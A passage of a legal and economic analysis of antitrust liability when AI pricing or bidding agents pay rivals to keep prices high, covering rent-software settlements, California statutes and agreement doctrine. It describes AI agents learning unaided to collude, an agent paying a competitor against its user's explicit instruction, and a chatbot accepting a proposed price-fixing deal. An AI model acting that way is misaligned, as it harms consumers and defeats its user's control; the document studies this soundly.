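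Besides its allegations about the shared software, the Justice Department alleged that the landlords had talked to one another about rents, pricing strategies and the settings they used in RealPage's software. In a separate claim, it accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software.

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. It may no longer use competing landlords' private data in real time to recommend rents, Fortune (2025) reported, and any such data it uses to train its software must be at least a year old. It also may not report rental data to subscribers for any area smaller than a state, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025). The company paid no penalty. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that there was no trial or admission, so the settlement leaves both of the government's theories untested.

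Willow Bridge's proposed settlement followed in July 2026. It would bar the landlord from using software that relies on competitors' private data, and from pooling the data of different property owners even when all of them are its clients. It would also bar software that sets a minimum rent, or that uses competing buildings' rents to limit how far a recommended rent can fall. To stop a rim from forming among competitors, Willow Bridge could not agree with a competitor that both will use a particular product. Government lawyers would be allowed to inspect the code of Willow Bridge's own pricing program.

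These settlements did not end the litigation. A group of states told the court that the government's deal with RealPage does not resolve their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Renters also sued, and a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for them, Strupp (2026) reported in November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

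Trial judges are still divided over such complaints. In *Duffy v. Yardi* (2024), a case about another company's rent software, a federal court in Washington State allowed a claim under the per se rule to proceed. Arnold & Porter contrasts it with a case against the travel technology company Amadeus that a federal court in Illinois dismissed in March 2026. Much may depend on what a program does with the data it receives, which outsiders can seldom see.

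### California's statute

California's AB 325 amended the state's antitrust statute from January 2026 to address shared pricing software. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", defined as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. The data need not be confidential, so a program that uses the prices posted outside a rival petrol station could qualify.

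The law forbids anyone to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which California already prohibited in general terms. It goes further by also forbidding a user or distributor to coerce anyone else into adopting the recommended price, even without a conspiracy.

AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case under the state's antitrust statute. A complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible, and it does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Plaintiffs could use this rule in any case under the statute, including one about payments, even if the firms shared no software.

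### Agents that pay each other directly

Suppose each of the two petrol stations builds its own pricing agent, and the agents pay each other for high prices. Most of the facts that saved the Atlantic City complaint are missing. No vendor collects data from both stations or tells one what to expect of the other, and the agents can read the prices they need from the signs. There is also no recommended price, so nobody can measure how often the stations accept one.

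The plaintiffs would have a record of payments between rivals, which the hotel guests lacked. The guests had to infer a connection between the hotels from what each one knew about the others. A record that one station paid the other on every day it charged $3.40 would show a direct connection, with no hub. But it would not prove that anyone at the second station knew the reason for the payments.

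Terms like those in the rent settlements would not stop these payments, because nearly all of those terms restrict the use of private data or the design of software that relies on it, and the stations' signs are public.

AB 325 has a similar gap. It covers pricing methods used by two or more people, and stations that each wrote their own program might not share one, although a plaintiff could argue that the payment arrangement is itself a shared method. The ban on coercion is unlikely to help, because a station that can refuse the money and set its own price is hardly being coerced.

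### A vendor that builds the payments in

The situation is different if both stations buy their agents from one vendor and the agents come with a payment feature. With this feature, each station pays the other $280 for every day the other keeps its price at $3.40.

If both charge $3.40, the two payments cancel and each station makes $360, as before. If one cuts to $3.35 and the other does not respond all day, the first makes $630 from drivers but owes its rival $280 and receives nothing, so it ends the day with $350. The cut now costs it $10, even without a reaction from the rival. The owners no longer need to watch each other's signs because the vendor's program checks the prices and settles the accounts.

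A shared vendor would also remove some practical obstacles to payments. Without one, the stronger bidder in the first-price auction would have to guess what the item is worth to the weaker bidder, but a vendor that serves both may know. The vendor could also hold deposits, so that neither customer had to trust the other to pay. A vendor that controls both agents could coordinate them without payments, much as a shared advertising agency can, but payments would let it divide the gain so that both customers wanted to stay.

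Each of these services would give a plaintiff more evidence. A vendor that sets one bidder's payment by looking up the other's private valuation is using a competitor's confidential data, which was the central allegation in *Cornish-Adebiyi* and was missing in *Gibson*. A vendor that reports losing bids so that its program can calculate what each customer owes is also passing on private data. If a vendor advertised that the payment feature works best when competitors also switch it on, that would be better evidence than the remark about a "race to the bottom", because a feature that pays competitors is useless to a firm whose competitors cannot receive the money.

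The customers' best reply, based on *Gibson*, would be that the license does not oblige a petrol station to charge $3.40. Its owner can charge whatever she likes and forgo $280, just as a Las Vegas hotel could ignore a recommendation. If the feature used only public prices, the Ninth Circuit might treat the license as another ordinary sales contract. But a recommendation does not change the profit from each price. Under this license, a station that undercuts its rival loses money the rival would otherwise have paid it. That loss is a restraint, and the Las Vegas guests could not identify one like it in the hotels' licenses.

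Bidders could also argue that their agents do not comply often enough to suggest a plan. In the first-price auction, the weaker bidder's agent bids zero in only three quarters of the rounds, well below the hotels' 90%, and the Third Circuit warned that routine departures might defeat a claim. But these departures are part of how the scheme works, since the agent keeps trying other bids while the payment is in force. A better measure would be how often a bid of zero brought a payment, which it did every time.

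Knowledge would be hardest to prove if the vendor turned the feature on by default and described it only in technical documents. An owner might know that the station across the road used the same brand of pricing software, but she would not know that the two programs were exchanging money. The Atlantic City complaint survived because it alleged much more than this about every hotel. An owner who noticed the payments on her monthly statement, asked the vendor what they were for and left the feature on would be much closer to the hotels' position.

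## Agreement when no human agrees

Many users will never notice such payments, let alone decide to keep them. Suppose that two firms build their own agents, no vendor connects them, and nobody at the firm that receives the money knows about it. A plaintiff would then have to find the agreement in what the programs did, and might argue as follows:

1. A payment policy is an offer, because it promises a rival money for a high price or a low bid.
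2. The rival accepts by charging that price, or making that bid, and keeping the money.
3. An agent's acts are its user's acts.
4. So the two users agreed not to compete.

The argument is in most danger at the second step, since people cannot ordinarily accept an offer they have never heard of.

### Offers that people accept by acting

In a unilateral contract, a person accepts an offer by doing something instead of making a promise. If a newspaper advertisement promises $10 for the return of a lost dog, whoever sees it and brings the dog back can claim the $10. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, recalls that Richard Posner used this example in his 1969 reply to Turner. Posner returned to the comparison as a judge in a 2002 corn syrup case. In a passage that Harrington (2019) quotes in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Posner wrote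 that a firm that raises its price expecting competitors to do the same can be said to make an offer, which they "accept by raising their prices".

An ordinary price increase only loosely resembles the advertisement about the dog. A station owner who posts a price of $3.40 promises her rival nothing, and she may go back to $3.10 at noon. If her sign were an offer, nearly all tacit collusion would be agreement, a conclusion courts have rejected. A payment policy resembles the advertisement much more closely, because it specifies what the rival has to do and how much it will get, and only the rival gets the money.

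The payment of 0.01 for a bid of zero is an offer in this sense, but the bond in the second-price auction is not, because it requires nothing of the rival.

However, a firm doesn't have to tell its rival about its payment policy, and the agents in the payment model never read one another's policies. Under the traditional rule, someone who returns a lost dog without having heard of the reward has no contract, because he wasn't responding to an offer. But a rival could eventually learn the policy from the payments. If $2.10 arrives after every high price and never after a low one, anybody who looked at a month of records could work out the terms.

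The plaintiff also doesn't need to prove an enforceable contract. In the leading American antitrust treatise, Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp accept that firms can have an agreement for antitrust purposes even if their arrangement "falls short of forming a contract". Asil and Wollmann (2024) rely on the treatise in *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, a law review article about pricing by language models. No court would enforce a price-fixing contract. The users would therefore not escape liability just because a formality was missing, but the plaintiff still has to show some outward sign that the second firm assented.

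### A letter to eight film distributors

The best American authority for agreement without a meeting is the Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939). In 1934 the manager of two affiliated theater chains, mostly in Texas, wrote to eight film distributors, and each letter named all eight as recipients. He asked them to make the cheaper theaters, which showed films after his did, charge at least 25 cents for an evening seat and stop including his best films in double bills. The distributors introduced much of what he asked for. The government had no direct evidence that they had discussed it with one another.

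The Court inferred that the distributors had acted together. It added that competitors conspire if they accept an invitation to join a plan that will restrain trade, "knowing that concerted action is contemplated". In a passage printed in the film trade paper Harrison's Reports (1939), the Court explained that each distributor knew the others had received the same request and that the plan would work only if they cooperated. Each soon learned that the others had joined, and knowing this, they all renewed the arrangement for two more years.

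A distributor that imposed these terms alone would have lost business with the cheaper theaters to the other seven, so it made sense to comply only if the others did. A paid agent, however, gains from charging a high price whatever anyone else does. In the example with two sellers, the second seller's agent earns 3.10 from a high price and 3 from a low one even while the first seller charges the low price. Because the agent does not need others to cooperate, a court could not infer a common plan from such a need.

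On the other hand, a plaintiff challenging a payment policy has less to infer than in *Interstate Circuit*. There the invitation came from a customer, and the Court had to find a further agreement among the distributors. A payment policy is an offer from one competitor to another, so if the second seller accepts it, the two have agreed directly.

*Section 1 of The Sherman Act*, a legal guide, collects rulings that acquiescing in an illegal scheme violates the Act and that even reluctant participants can be liable. The second seller therefore could not avoid liability by arguing that the payments were the first seller's idea. But acquiescence requires knowledge, so a person who did not know about the payments could not have acquiesced in them.

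*Interstate Circuit and Conspiracy Theories* argues that courts and commentators have long relied on an incorrect account of what happened in the case, and describes a negotiated deal instead. If that is right, the distributors' conduct is poor evidence that firms can agree just by answering a letter. The legal rule still stands, though, and the Justice Department relied on rulings of this kind in the frozen potato case.

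### Can a program accept an offer?

In July 2023, Asil and Wollmann tried to make an agreement with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. They told it that it was "PricingGPT" and had to maximize a company's profits. Posing as the manager of the only competitor, they proposed that both companies raise prices by 20%. The model replied that it accepted. In other sessions it replied that it had no authority to decide, or suggested negotiating a strategy that would not break antitrust law.

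Contract law generally judges agreement by what the parties express, whatever they privately think. Asil and Wollmann argue that courts should treat the model's reply as they would a manager's, because the competitor would rely on it in the same way and customers would pay the same higher prices.

A no-regret agent does not write a reply to a competitor's offer. If the second seller received its $2.10 for each high price from a tax credit instead of from its rival, the agent would record the same payoffs and settle on the same price. Its conduct therefore cannot show that it was responding to the offer.

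People follow payoffs too. The Chattanooga pipe company let competitors take jobs whenever the bonus was worth more than the work. But its managers knew who was paying the bonus and why, and they could have refused it. An agent that receives only a total payoff for each round lacks that information.

A language model that manages prices might also read the payment records, where the rival's name appears beside each transfer, and write in its notes that it was keeping the price high to keep receiving the payments. For a plaintiff, that note would be much better evidence of agreement than a table of bids from a no-regret agent.

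Harrington doubts that even this would be enough. He draws on the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but has a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the man answers questions in Chinese correctly without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not the same as understanding. Courts describe an agreement as a mutual understanding, so Harrington reasons that each program would have to understand that the other was keeping its price high because it expected its rival to do the same. He thinks judges are unlikely to accept that programs can do this.

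Asil and Wollmann reply with Alan Turing's argument that behavior is also how we judge whether other people think. A court could probably avoid the dispute, because courts already convict companies, which have no minds either, by attributing to them what their people do and know.

### What the agent does and what the user knows

Employers are responsible for what their employees do on the job. In 1909 the Supreme Court applied this principle to crimes an employee commits within the scope of his work and for the company's benefit. Later courts have enforced it strictly in antitrust cases. Harrington cites a 1983 ruling against Basic Construction, a road builder, that a company can be guilty even if its employees fixed bids against its express instructions. Asil and Wollmann recount that in *Hilton Hotels* (1972) the Ninth Circuit upheld a company's conviction without identifying a guilty employee.

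If a pricing agent counted as an employee, the third step of the plaintiff's argument would be easy, because the user put the agent in charge of prices and keeps the profits. Asil and Wollmann favor this approach, partly because a firm could otherwise escape the law by letting software negotiate for it and deliberately avoiding finding out what the software did.

But the law more often treats software as a tool. A price that a manager works out on a calculator is her own, and if an agent is a tool, its acts are likewise its user's. The plaintiff must then find a person who knew what the payment was for, because a tool has no knowledge that a court could attribute to its user.

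American statutes on electronic commerce take this approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, is in force in 49 states. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. The drafters explained that the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". The federal E-SIGN Act similarly bars denying a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents made it, as long as their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

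These statutes remove an objection to contracts between programs, but they do not make every exchange between programs a contract. UETA applies only if the parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court may infer from their conduct, and E-SIGN does not settle when an agent's action is attributable to its user. A retailer that puts an ordering program online wants it to make contracts, but an advertiser that deploys a bidding agent wants it to bid, and may never have imagined that a competitor would send it money. Neither statute deals with antitrust, and Asil and Wollmann use UETA only as an analogy. The analogy has some force, because a firm that would enforce a contract its program made without human involvement is in a poor position to argue that programs cannot agree.

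In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. B2C2 traded on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. When the exchange showed too few orders, B2C2's program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. In April 2017 a fault emptied most of the order book, and the exchange's software, which was closing out two other customers' positions, bought ether from B2C2 at the fallback price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known, or should have known, that nobody would willingly pay such a price.

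The majority ruled for B2C2. Both sides' programs were deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same outputs), so they looked to the programmer's state of mind from the time the program was written until the trade. B2C2's programmer had not set the fallback price to exploit anyone's mistake. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and in his view such a trader would have realized immediately that something had gone wrong.

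The majority's test works well against a user who writes a payment policy, since that user knows exactly when the agent will pay and what for, but it works badly against the firm that receives the money. That firm's programmer may have written a general learning rule years before a competitor offered it anything, and what a learning agent does later depends much less on what the programmer had in mind. Lord Mance's question would help the plaintiff more, although he asked it in dissent, in a contract case from another country. An owner who learned that the station across the road had paid her on every day of high prices, and on no other day, would almost certainly understand what the payments were for.

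American criminal law can combine what different employees know and attribute it to their company. In *Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. One employee handled several checks for the same customer that together exceeded the limit, while another knew the reporting rule. The First Circuit held that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them. At a firm that receives payments, a bookkeeper might see daily transfers from a competitor while a pricing analyst sees that prices are unusually high on the same days. Their combined knowledge comes close to knowledge of the offer. However, Asil and Wollmann acknowledge that courts have mostly confined the doctrine to knowledge and have not used it to construct a purpose that no single employee had. Some appeals courts have been unwilling to follow it at all.

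California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability. A user could also still argue that there was no agreement, because the plaintiff has to prove one before any defense is needed. As a state law, AB 316 cannot change what Section 1 requires.

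Federal prosecutors take much the same view of the excuse. In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, considered a conspirator who sends an autonomous agent to coordinate with the other conspirators' agents. He said that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". For him, the issue is whether somebody knowingly used a system to do what he could not lawfully do himself. That describes a manager who sets up payments to a rival, but not one who switched on a learning agent and thought no more about it.

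It is sometimes hard to decide which person to look at. McCormick and White (2026), in *The robots are coming and inventing cartels*, ask whether an English court would hold the AI model's provider or the person who set the individual agent's parameters responsible for a cartel among agents. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts map how people, organizations and AI systems each contributed to an outcome. Such a map could help a court trace a payment to the employee who authorized it, but it cannot establish an agreement if no one on it knew of the payment.

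### Awareness and foresight in Europe

The European cases deal more directly with a firm that says it did not know. In *Eturas*, more than thirty Lithuanian travel agencies used the same booking system. Its administrator sent them a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on discounts, then changed the software to apply the cap. An agency could still give a bigger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. Some agencies said they had never read the message.

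The EU's Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message and did not distance itself from it could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. But sending the message did not by itself prove that anyone had read it, so the national court needed other evidence and had to give each agency a fair chance to rebut it.

The Court said a clear objection to the administrator could be enough for an agency to distance itself, as could evidence that it had regularly given discounts above the cap. The agency did not have to write to everyone else who had received the message, since it might not know who they were.

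*VM Remonts* (2016) concerned an outside contractor. Three companies had bid to supply food to schools and nurseries in a Latvian town. A consultant working on one company's bid used it to set the other two, each about 5% below the last. The first company said it had known nothing about this. The Court of Justice held that a company answers for an independent contractor's collusion in any of three situations:

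- The contractor was really working under the company's direction or control.
- The company knew what its competitors and the contractor were trying to do and meant to contribute.
- The company could reasonably have foreseen what they would do and was prepared to accept the risk.

For an employee, the Court applied a stricter rule. The employee's acts are the company's, whether or not the management knew about them.

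A firm controls a program it runs itself in a way that it does not control an outside consultant, so a European authority would have a good argument for the stricter rule. *Agentic AI*, a client note from the law firm Linklaters, warns that antitrust rules apply whether an AI agent or a person makes a decision. An agent that an outside vendor operates looks more like the Latvian consultant. A firm using such an agent would have as its best defense that nobody could reasonably have foreseen payments between competitors' agents, but that defense weakens as more people publish explanations of how to make these payments.

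American law has no equivalent of foreseeing a risk and accepting it. The Supreme Court wrote in *Gypsum* that recklessness and negligence "have no place" in judging criminal intent in antitrust cases. A civil plaintiff need not prove criminal intent but must still show a conscious commitment to a common scheme. However, American courts often treat someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it. A manager who asked the engineers not to tell him where the extra income came from would risk liability under both American and European law.

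### Harrington, Hovenkamp and Sethi

Agents can learn to collude without payments, which is the subject of Harrington's article. He describes simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which two programs each chose a high or a low price a million times. Unlike the no-regret agents in the payment model, these programs based each price on both firms' prices in the previous round, so they could learn to answer a price cut with a cut of their own. In 18.3% of 1,000 runs, the programs learned to always charge the low price, but in more than half they learned some scheme of reward and punishment that kept the price high. They needed 165,000 rounds on average, or 115 days at one round a minute.

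In 2019 Harrington thought nobody could yet say whether this would happen in a real market. Sethi cites a later study of German petrol stations, which found that where two stations competed only with each other, margins rose by 29% if both adopted pricing software but didn't change if only one did.

Harrington concludes that collusion of this kind does not violate Section 1, for two reasons. Courts look for an overt act of communication, and there is none when programs only monitor prices. The managers also have no mutual understanding, because each adopted a program without foreseeing what it would learn.

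Harrington's first reason assumes that the programs use only ordinary market data, such as prices and sales, and send each other nothing else. Payments break that assumption, because a transfer that arrives only after a high price is not market data. He accepts that programs would violate the Sherman Act if they coordinated through messages unrelated to normal competition. His second reason still holds, at least for a firm that doesn't know it is being paid.

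Harrington does not want the gap to remain. He proposes to prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright, whether or not the firms agreed to anything. Judges tolerate tacit collusion partly because they cannot see inside a manager's head, but experts can read a program's code, or feed it data and record the prices it sets. He would judge a list of prohibited algorithms by the ratio

LR = Pr(prohibited | collusive) / Pr(prohibited | competitive).

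If a list included 80% of collusive algorithms and 5% of competitive ones, its ratio would be 16. If it included 80% of both, the ratio would be 1, and finding an algorithm on the list would not help determine whether it was collusive.

Payments fit Harrington's definition of collusion unusually well. He defines it as a scheme that rewards a firm for keeping prices high and punishes it when it doesn't, and a payment policy states the reward explicitly. But an expert who examined only the pricing algorithms might find nothing wrong, because the paid agent has no such scheme of its own and chooses whatever earns it the most, as a competitive agent would.

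Hovenkamp keeps the agreement requirement. He argues that algorithmic collusion "requires human participation as well" and that liability depends on what the people agreed to do. He considers the case easy when firms commit themselves to a program's prices or let the program's supplier control their prices. On this view, two users who knowingly run matching payment policies face a serious risk of liability, but users whose agents worked out the payments unaided may not have agreed to anything.

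Under that view, people can still be responsible for more than they explicitly order. In *Cartel Management Services*, a 2026 paper that Sethi quotes, Hovenkamp and Thibault Schrepel hold people responsible for "the reasonably anticipated consequences of their actions." The paper is about intermediaries that coordinate competitors' prices. If courts applied the same standard to separate agents, a user who gave an agent money, a list of competitors and an order to maximize profit would struggle to argue that they couldn't have anticipated what it did.

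Sethi thinks there is no gap to fill because tacit collusion already counts as joint action, for the reason Posner gave. In Sethi's view, courts allow it only because they cannot reliably tell it from competition and, as Turner pointed out, have no workable remedy. Neither problem arises with a collusive algorithm, because experts can test it and a court can order a firm to change it. Sethi therefore classes collusion by algorithm as a tacit agreement, which Section 1 prohibits, and considers the users' intent relevant only as a clue to the likely effects.

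Payments strengthen this argument considerably. Critics of such theories ask whether two gas station owners would also be colluding if they bought binoculars to read each other's price signs. Sethi answers that binoculars are just as useful for competing. A payment for charging more doesn't have that competitive use, and a court can prohibit it without taking away anything customers value.

Sethi's argument depends on courts having tolerated tacit collusion only because it is hard to prove and remedy, but courts have also given another reason. In a 2010 opinion that Sethi quotes, the Third Circuit said both that parallel pricing is not an agreement within the meaning of the Act and that courts have no good remedy for it. A judge who takes the first of those reasons seriously will still want evidence that the second firm assented. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court also distinguished independent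 decisions from agreements without referring to how easily a court could tell a firm to stop.

One of Sethi's proposed remedies, a court order that firms remove rivals' past prices from their agents' memory, would also fail against payments. Without those prices, an agent can't punish a rival's earlier price cut. But a paid agent doesn't need to remember past prices, because the payment arrives in the same round as the high price and makes that price more profitable immediately.

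### Four deployments

How much of this matters depends on who set up the payments and who knew about them.

| Deployment | What the users know at the start | The plaintiff's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both users write payment policies | Each knows its own policy | Each user may have acted alone |
| One user writes a policy and the other's agent responds | Only the payer knows | The other user accepted nothing knowingly |
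| Both users permit transfers and the agents learn to pay | Neither knows | No person chose to pay a rival |
| An agent pays against its instructions | The user knows the risk, but not the payments | The user tried to prevent them |

**Both users write policies.** The two sellers pay each other $2.10 a day for high prices. Each adopted its policy separately, and in traditional contract law two identical offers that cross in the mail do not make a contract. Each can also say that it was only maximizing its own profit. A seller that stopped paying while the other continued would earn about 3.10 instead of 5, because the other seller's agent would go back to the low price.

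That defense becomes hard to believe after the first few days. Each user receives money under the other's policy, can see that the two payments cancel, and keeps paying. The arrangement is profitable at 5 each only because both users continue it, much as the box makers in *Container* shared their prices because they expected prices in return. *Interstate Circuit* fits this deployment better than it fits the others, and a court that found an agreement here would probably apply the per se rule.

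**One user writes a policy.** Suppose an advertiser pays a weaker rival's agent 25 cents for each bid of zero. If the rival's user knows nothing about it, the plaintiff can show that the advertiser knowingly made an offer, but not that the rival's user knowingly accepted it. Because an agreement needs two parties, even the advertiser that planned everything might avoid liability under Section 1, as Robert Crandall did when Braniff's head turned down his proposal. The FTC could still proceed against the advertiser alone under Section 5.

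The rival's ignorance would be hard to maintain, however. Its agent bids zero in about three quarters of the rounds, so over 100,000 auctions the rival would collect 25 cents about 75,000 times, or $18,750, for auctions in which its agent bid zero. A firm that used to make nothing from those auctions would have an obvious reason to ask where the money came from.

**The agents discover payments.** Both users give their agents a budget for buying data and services, and the agents learn that sending some of it to each other raises profits, as Yang and colleagues' agents did in simpler games. No person makes or accepts an offer. Harrington and Hovenkamp would probably find no violation of Section 1 unless the users had expected this. Sethi would probably find one, because the payments are avoidable and serve no good purpose. Under *VM Remonts*, it would count against the users if the budget could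 go to any recipient, if the agents had their competitors' wallet addresses, or if test runs had already shown such payments.

**The agent disobeys.** A user tells its agent never to pay a competitor, but the agent buys a worthless market report from a rival's agent for $2.10 on days when the rival's price is high. Liability depends on whether the agent is treated as an employee or a tool. If it is like an employee, the instruction is no defense, as in Basic Construction, and if the rival's agent also disobeyed, both firms could be guilty of a conspiracy they had forbidden. If it is a tool, no person intended the payment or agreed to anything.

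The rule for employees exists partly to make firms supervise their staff, and firms need at least as much encouragement to supervise software. But the rule developed for workers who had themselves decided to collude, and a court might hesitate to base a felony conviction entirely on the acts of two programs. Civil liability seems more likely. In Europe, the instruction could even hurt the user, because it shows that the user foresaw the danger. Whether the user also accepted the risk would depend on what it did to enforce the instruction, such as blocking payments to competitors and checking what the agent had bought.

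### Once somebody notices

The legal analysis of all four deployments changes when a person at each firm understands the payments and lets them continue. Suppose the second seller's bookkeeper reports after ninety days that a competitor has been sending $2.10 whenever the price is high. The owner reads the report, keeps the money and leaves the agent running. She now knows what the competitor is offering and what she has to do to earn it. Her position is then much like that of the distributors who renewed their arrangement after learning that the others had joined. Under *Eturas*, a European authority could presume that she was taking part in a concerted practice.

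In the third and fourth deployments, the payer also has to notice the payments. If the second owner, who is being paid, understands the payments but the first doesn't know that its agent is making them, there is again only one person who knows.

The Supreme Court explained in *Gypsum* that a conspirator can withdraw by acting against the conspiracy's aims and making this known in a way likely to reach the others. Disapproving in private is not enough, but an owner could block the transfers and have her lawyer write to the competitor that she does not want them. She could also go to the authorities. If her company is the first to report the cartel and cooperates, the Justice Department can spare it a criminal conviction. Glad warned companies not to wait too long to report, because an employee may do so first. In January 2026 the department paid its first reward under a new whistleblower program,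 $1 million for information about bid rigging in online used-car auctions.

Returning the money might not stop the agent from charging the high price, because a learning agent responds to the payoffs in its own records. If the owner returns $2.10 a day from the company's bank account, but the agent's records still show 3.10 for a high price and 3 for a low one, the agent will keep charging the high price. Her competitor would then get the same restraint without paying for it, and she would have to explain to a court why she left her prices unchanged after learning what the payments were for.

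## Which rule should govern the payments

A station owner who doesn't know about the payments hasn't agreed to anything, but drivers pay as much as if she had. Courts and lawmakers could adopt one of several rules, some of which don't require an agreement. A broad rule would also stop some harmless payments, so the choice depends partly on how much good the payments can do.

### Who is outside the game

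Kolumbus and colleagues see a possible gain in efficiency from the payments as well as a risk. In their first example, a prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 1/3 each without payments. When one user pays the other's agent slightly more than 1/3 to cooperate, their total rises from 2/3 to 2. In symmetric games of this kind, payments guarantee the players at least half of the largest possible total, while without payments they may get an arbitrarily small fraction of it.

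A firm could cite this result in its defense, and sometimes the defense would be right. Suppose two delivery companies' robots share a loading bay and keep blocking each other. One company's agent pays the other company's agent 50 cents to send its robot ten minutes later. Both companies save time and no customer pays more. A law against all payments between competitors' agents would also prohibit this payment.

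The defense fails when the people who lose are not players, like the drivers who buy from the two petrol stations. When the price rises from $3.10 to $3.40 a gallon, the stations' joint profit rises from $200 to $720 a day, a gain of $520. Drivers pay 30 cents more on each of the 1,800 gallons they still buy, which costs them $540. If sales fall steadily as the price rises, drivers also lose about $30 in value from the 200 gallons they no longer buy. Their total loss is then about $570, which is $50 more than the stations gain.

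In the second-price auction, the payments themselves don't change the total value. The stronger bidder wins with or without them, and the auctioneer's revenue moves to the bidders. The auctioneer can respond by setting a minimum price, and a minimum of 0.50 would restore its revenue in the example. But an auctioneer that doesn't know the bidders' values will sometimes set the minimum too high, and the slot will then go unsold. In the first-price auction, value is lost even before the auctioneer reacts, because the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

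Advertisers might offer a more sympathetic version of the defense, arguing that a dominant platform overcharges them and that cheaper slots would let them charge shoppers less. Some of the saving could reach shoppers, but nothing in the theory requires the bidders to pass it on.

The efficiency defense therefore supports an exception for payments like the one at the loading bay, but not for payments in return for high prices or low bids.

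### If the firms agreed

Under a per se rule, a plaintiff would have to prove that two separate firms agreed, that the payment depended on one of them competing less, and that no genuine purchase explained the payment. The plaintiff would not have to define a market or estimate what prices would otherwise have been. The rule would cover two sellers who knowingly pay each other $2.10 a day, and it would cover a payment of 0.01 as well as one of 0.25.

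Under the rule of reason, the same plaintiff would also have to show harm to competition, and the firms could defend the payments by pointing to their benefits. For two petrol stations, the experts would argue about how far drivers will travel to save a few cents. The Supreme Court accepted that burden in *Actavis* because a patent might have justified the payment, but there is no comparable justification when a bidder pays a rival to bid zero.

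The rule of reason is better suited to deals that combine a real sale with a reward for high prices. Suppose one station buys its fuel from the other and gets ten cents off per gallon on days when its own pump price is at least $3.40. A court that could not tell whether the discount served the supply deal would have to look at the market.

One objection to a per se rule is that courts have barely seen the practice it would condemn. Courts have also narrowed the reach of per se rules over the years, as Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) recount in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. These are good reasons to define the forbidden payment narrowly, but weaker reasons to allow a full inquiry into payments that buy only restraint, since courts already know bidding rings well.

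Both tests require an agreement, so neither makes an ignorant recipient liable.

### Section 5 without an agreement

The FTC already has one case about a firm that allegedly steered its rivals' software. It alleges that Amazon's Project Nessie tool predicted whether other online stores would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's price when they seemed likely to, and kept it up if they did. The FTC put the extra profit at more than $1 billion. In September 2024, a federal judge in Washington State refused to dismiss the claim, which rests on Section 5 alone. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a law firm's finding that no federal court had upheld such a claim in over 40 years.

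The allegations against Amazon resemble a one-sided payment in that one firm plans everything and the others need not know that their programs are being led. However, Amazon did not have to pay the other stores, because their software followed anyway.

Mazumdar proposes a way to bring such cases more often. If one firm's program responds to a rival's price in a fixed way, the rival's program can work out the rule, much as an executive can learn a competitor's plans from a public earnings call. She would therefore treat the program as an announcement and, if it is collusive, as an invitation to collude. The FTC would first check that the market has few sellers, high barriers to entry, visible prices and frequent interaction. It would then look for a plus factor, either a price that is profitable only if rivals go along with it or a pattern of punishing rivals that depart from a price.

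Payments between agents fit her idea better than they fit her test. When only the first seller pays, its low price is profitable whatever its rival does, and neither agent has to punish the other. A sealed auction also lacks the visible prices she requires. But the payment makes sense only if the rival responds, so the FTC could apply her first plus factor to the payment instead of the price.

The FTC would still have to satisfy the courts' tests in *Ethyl* and *Boise Cascade* (1980). In *Boise Cascade*, the Ninth Circuit required proof of an actual effect on prices when the agency had no evidence of an agreement. Mazumdar wants courts to revisit both decisions because the judges did not foresee software that sets prices on its own. But the FTC might be able to meet both tests as they stand. A payment with no legitimate purpose would largely satisfy *Ethyl*, and records from before and after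 the payments began could help satisfy *Boise Cascade*.

Schwartz doubts that the invitation theory can cover accidental cases. Many small shops only switch on a pricing option that an online marketplace offers them, and it is a stretch to say that they are inviting anyone to conspire. His objection is strong when two agents learn to pay each other on their own, but very weak when a manager wrote the payment policy.

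Mazumdar would require firms that rely heavily on pricing algorithms to review them regularly, so that they know what the algorithms are doing. A firm that found its program colluding would have to change it, and one that deliberately avoided reviewing it could still be liable. Payments should be easier to review than a neural network, since the firm can start with a list of whom its agent has paid.

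### A duty to run an agent that rivals cannot steer

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let their programs price a biology textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27%. At one round a day, a $100 book would pass $23 million in less than two months. The textbook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before someone noticed.

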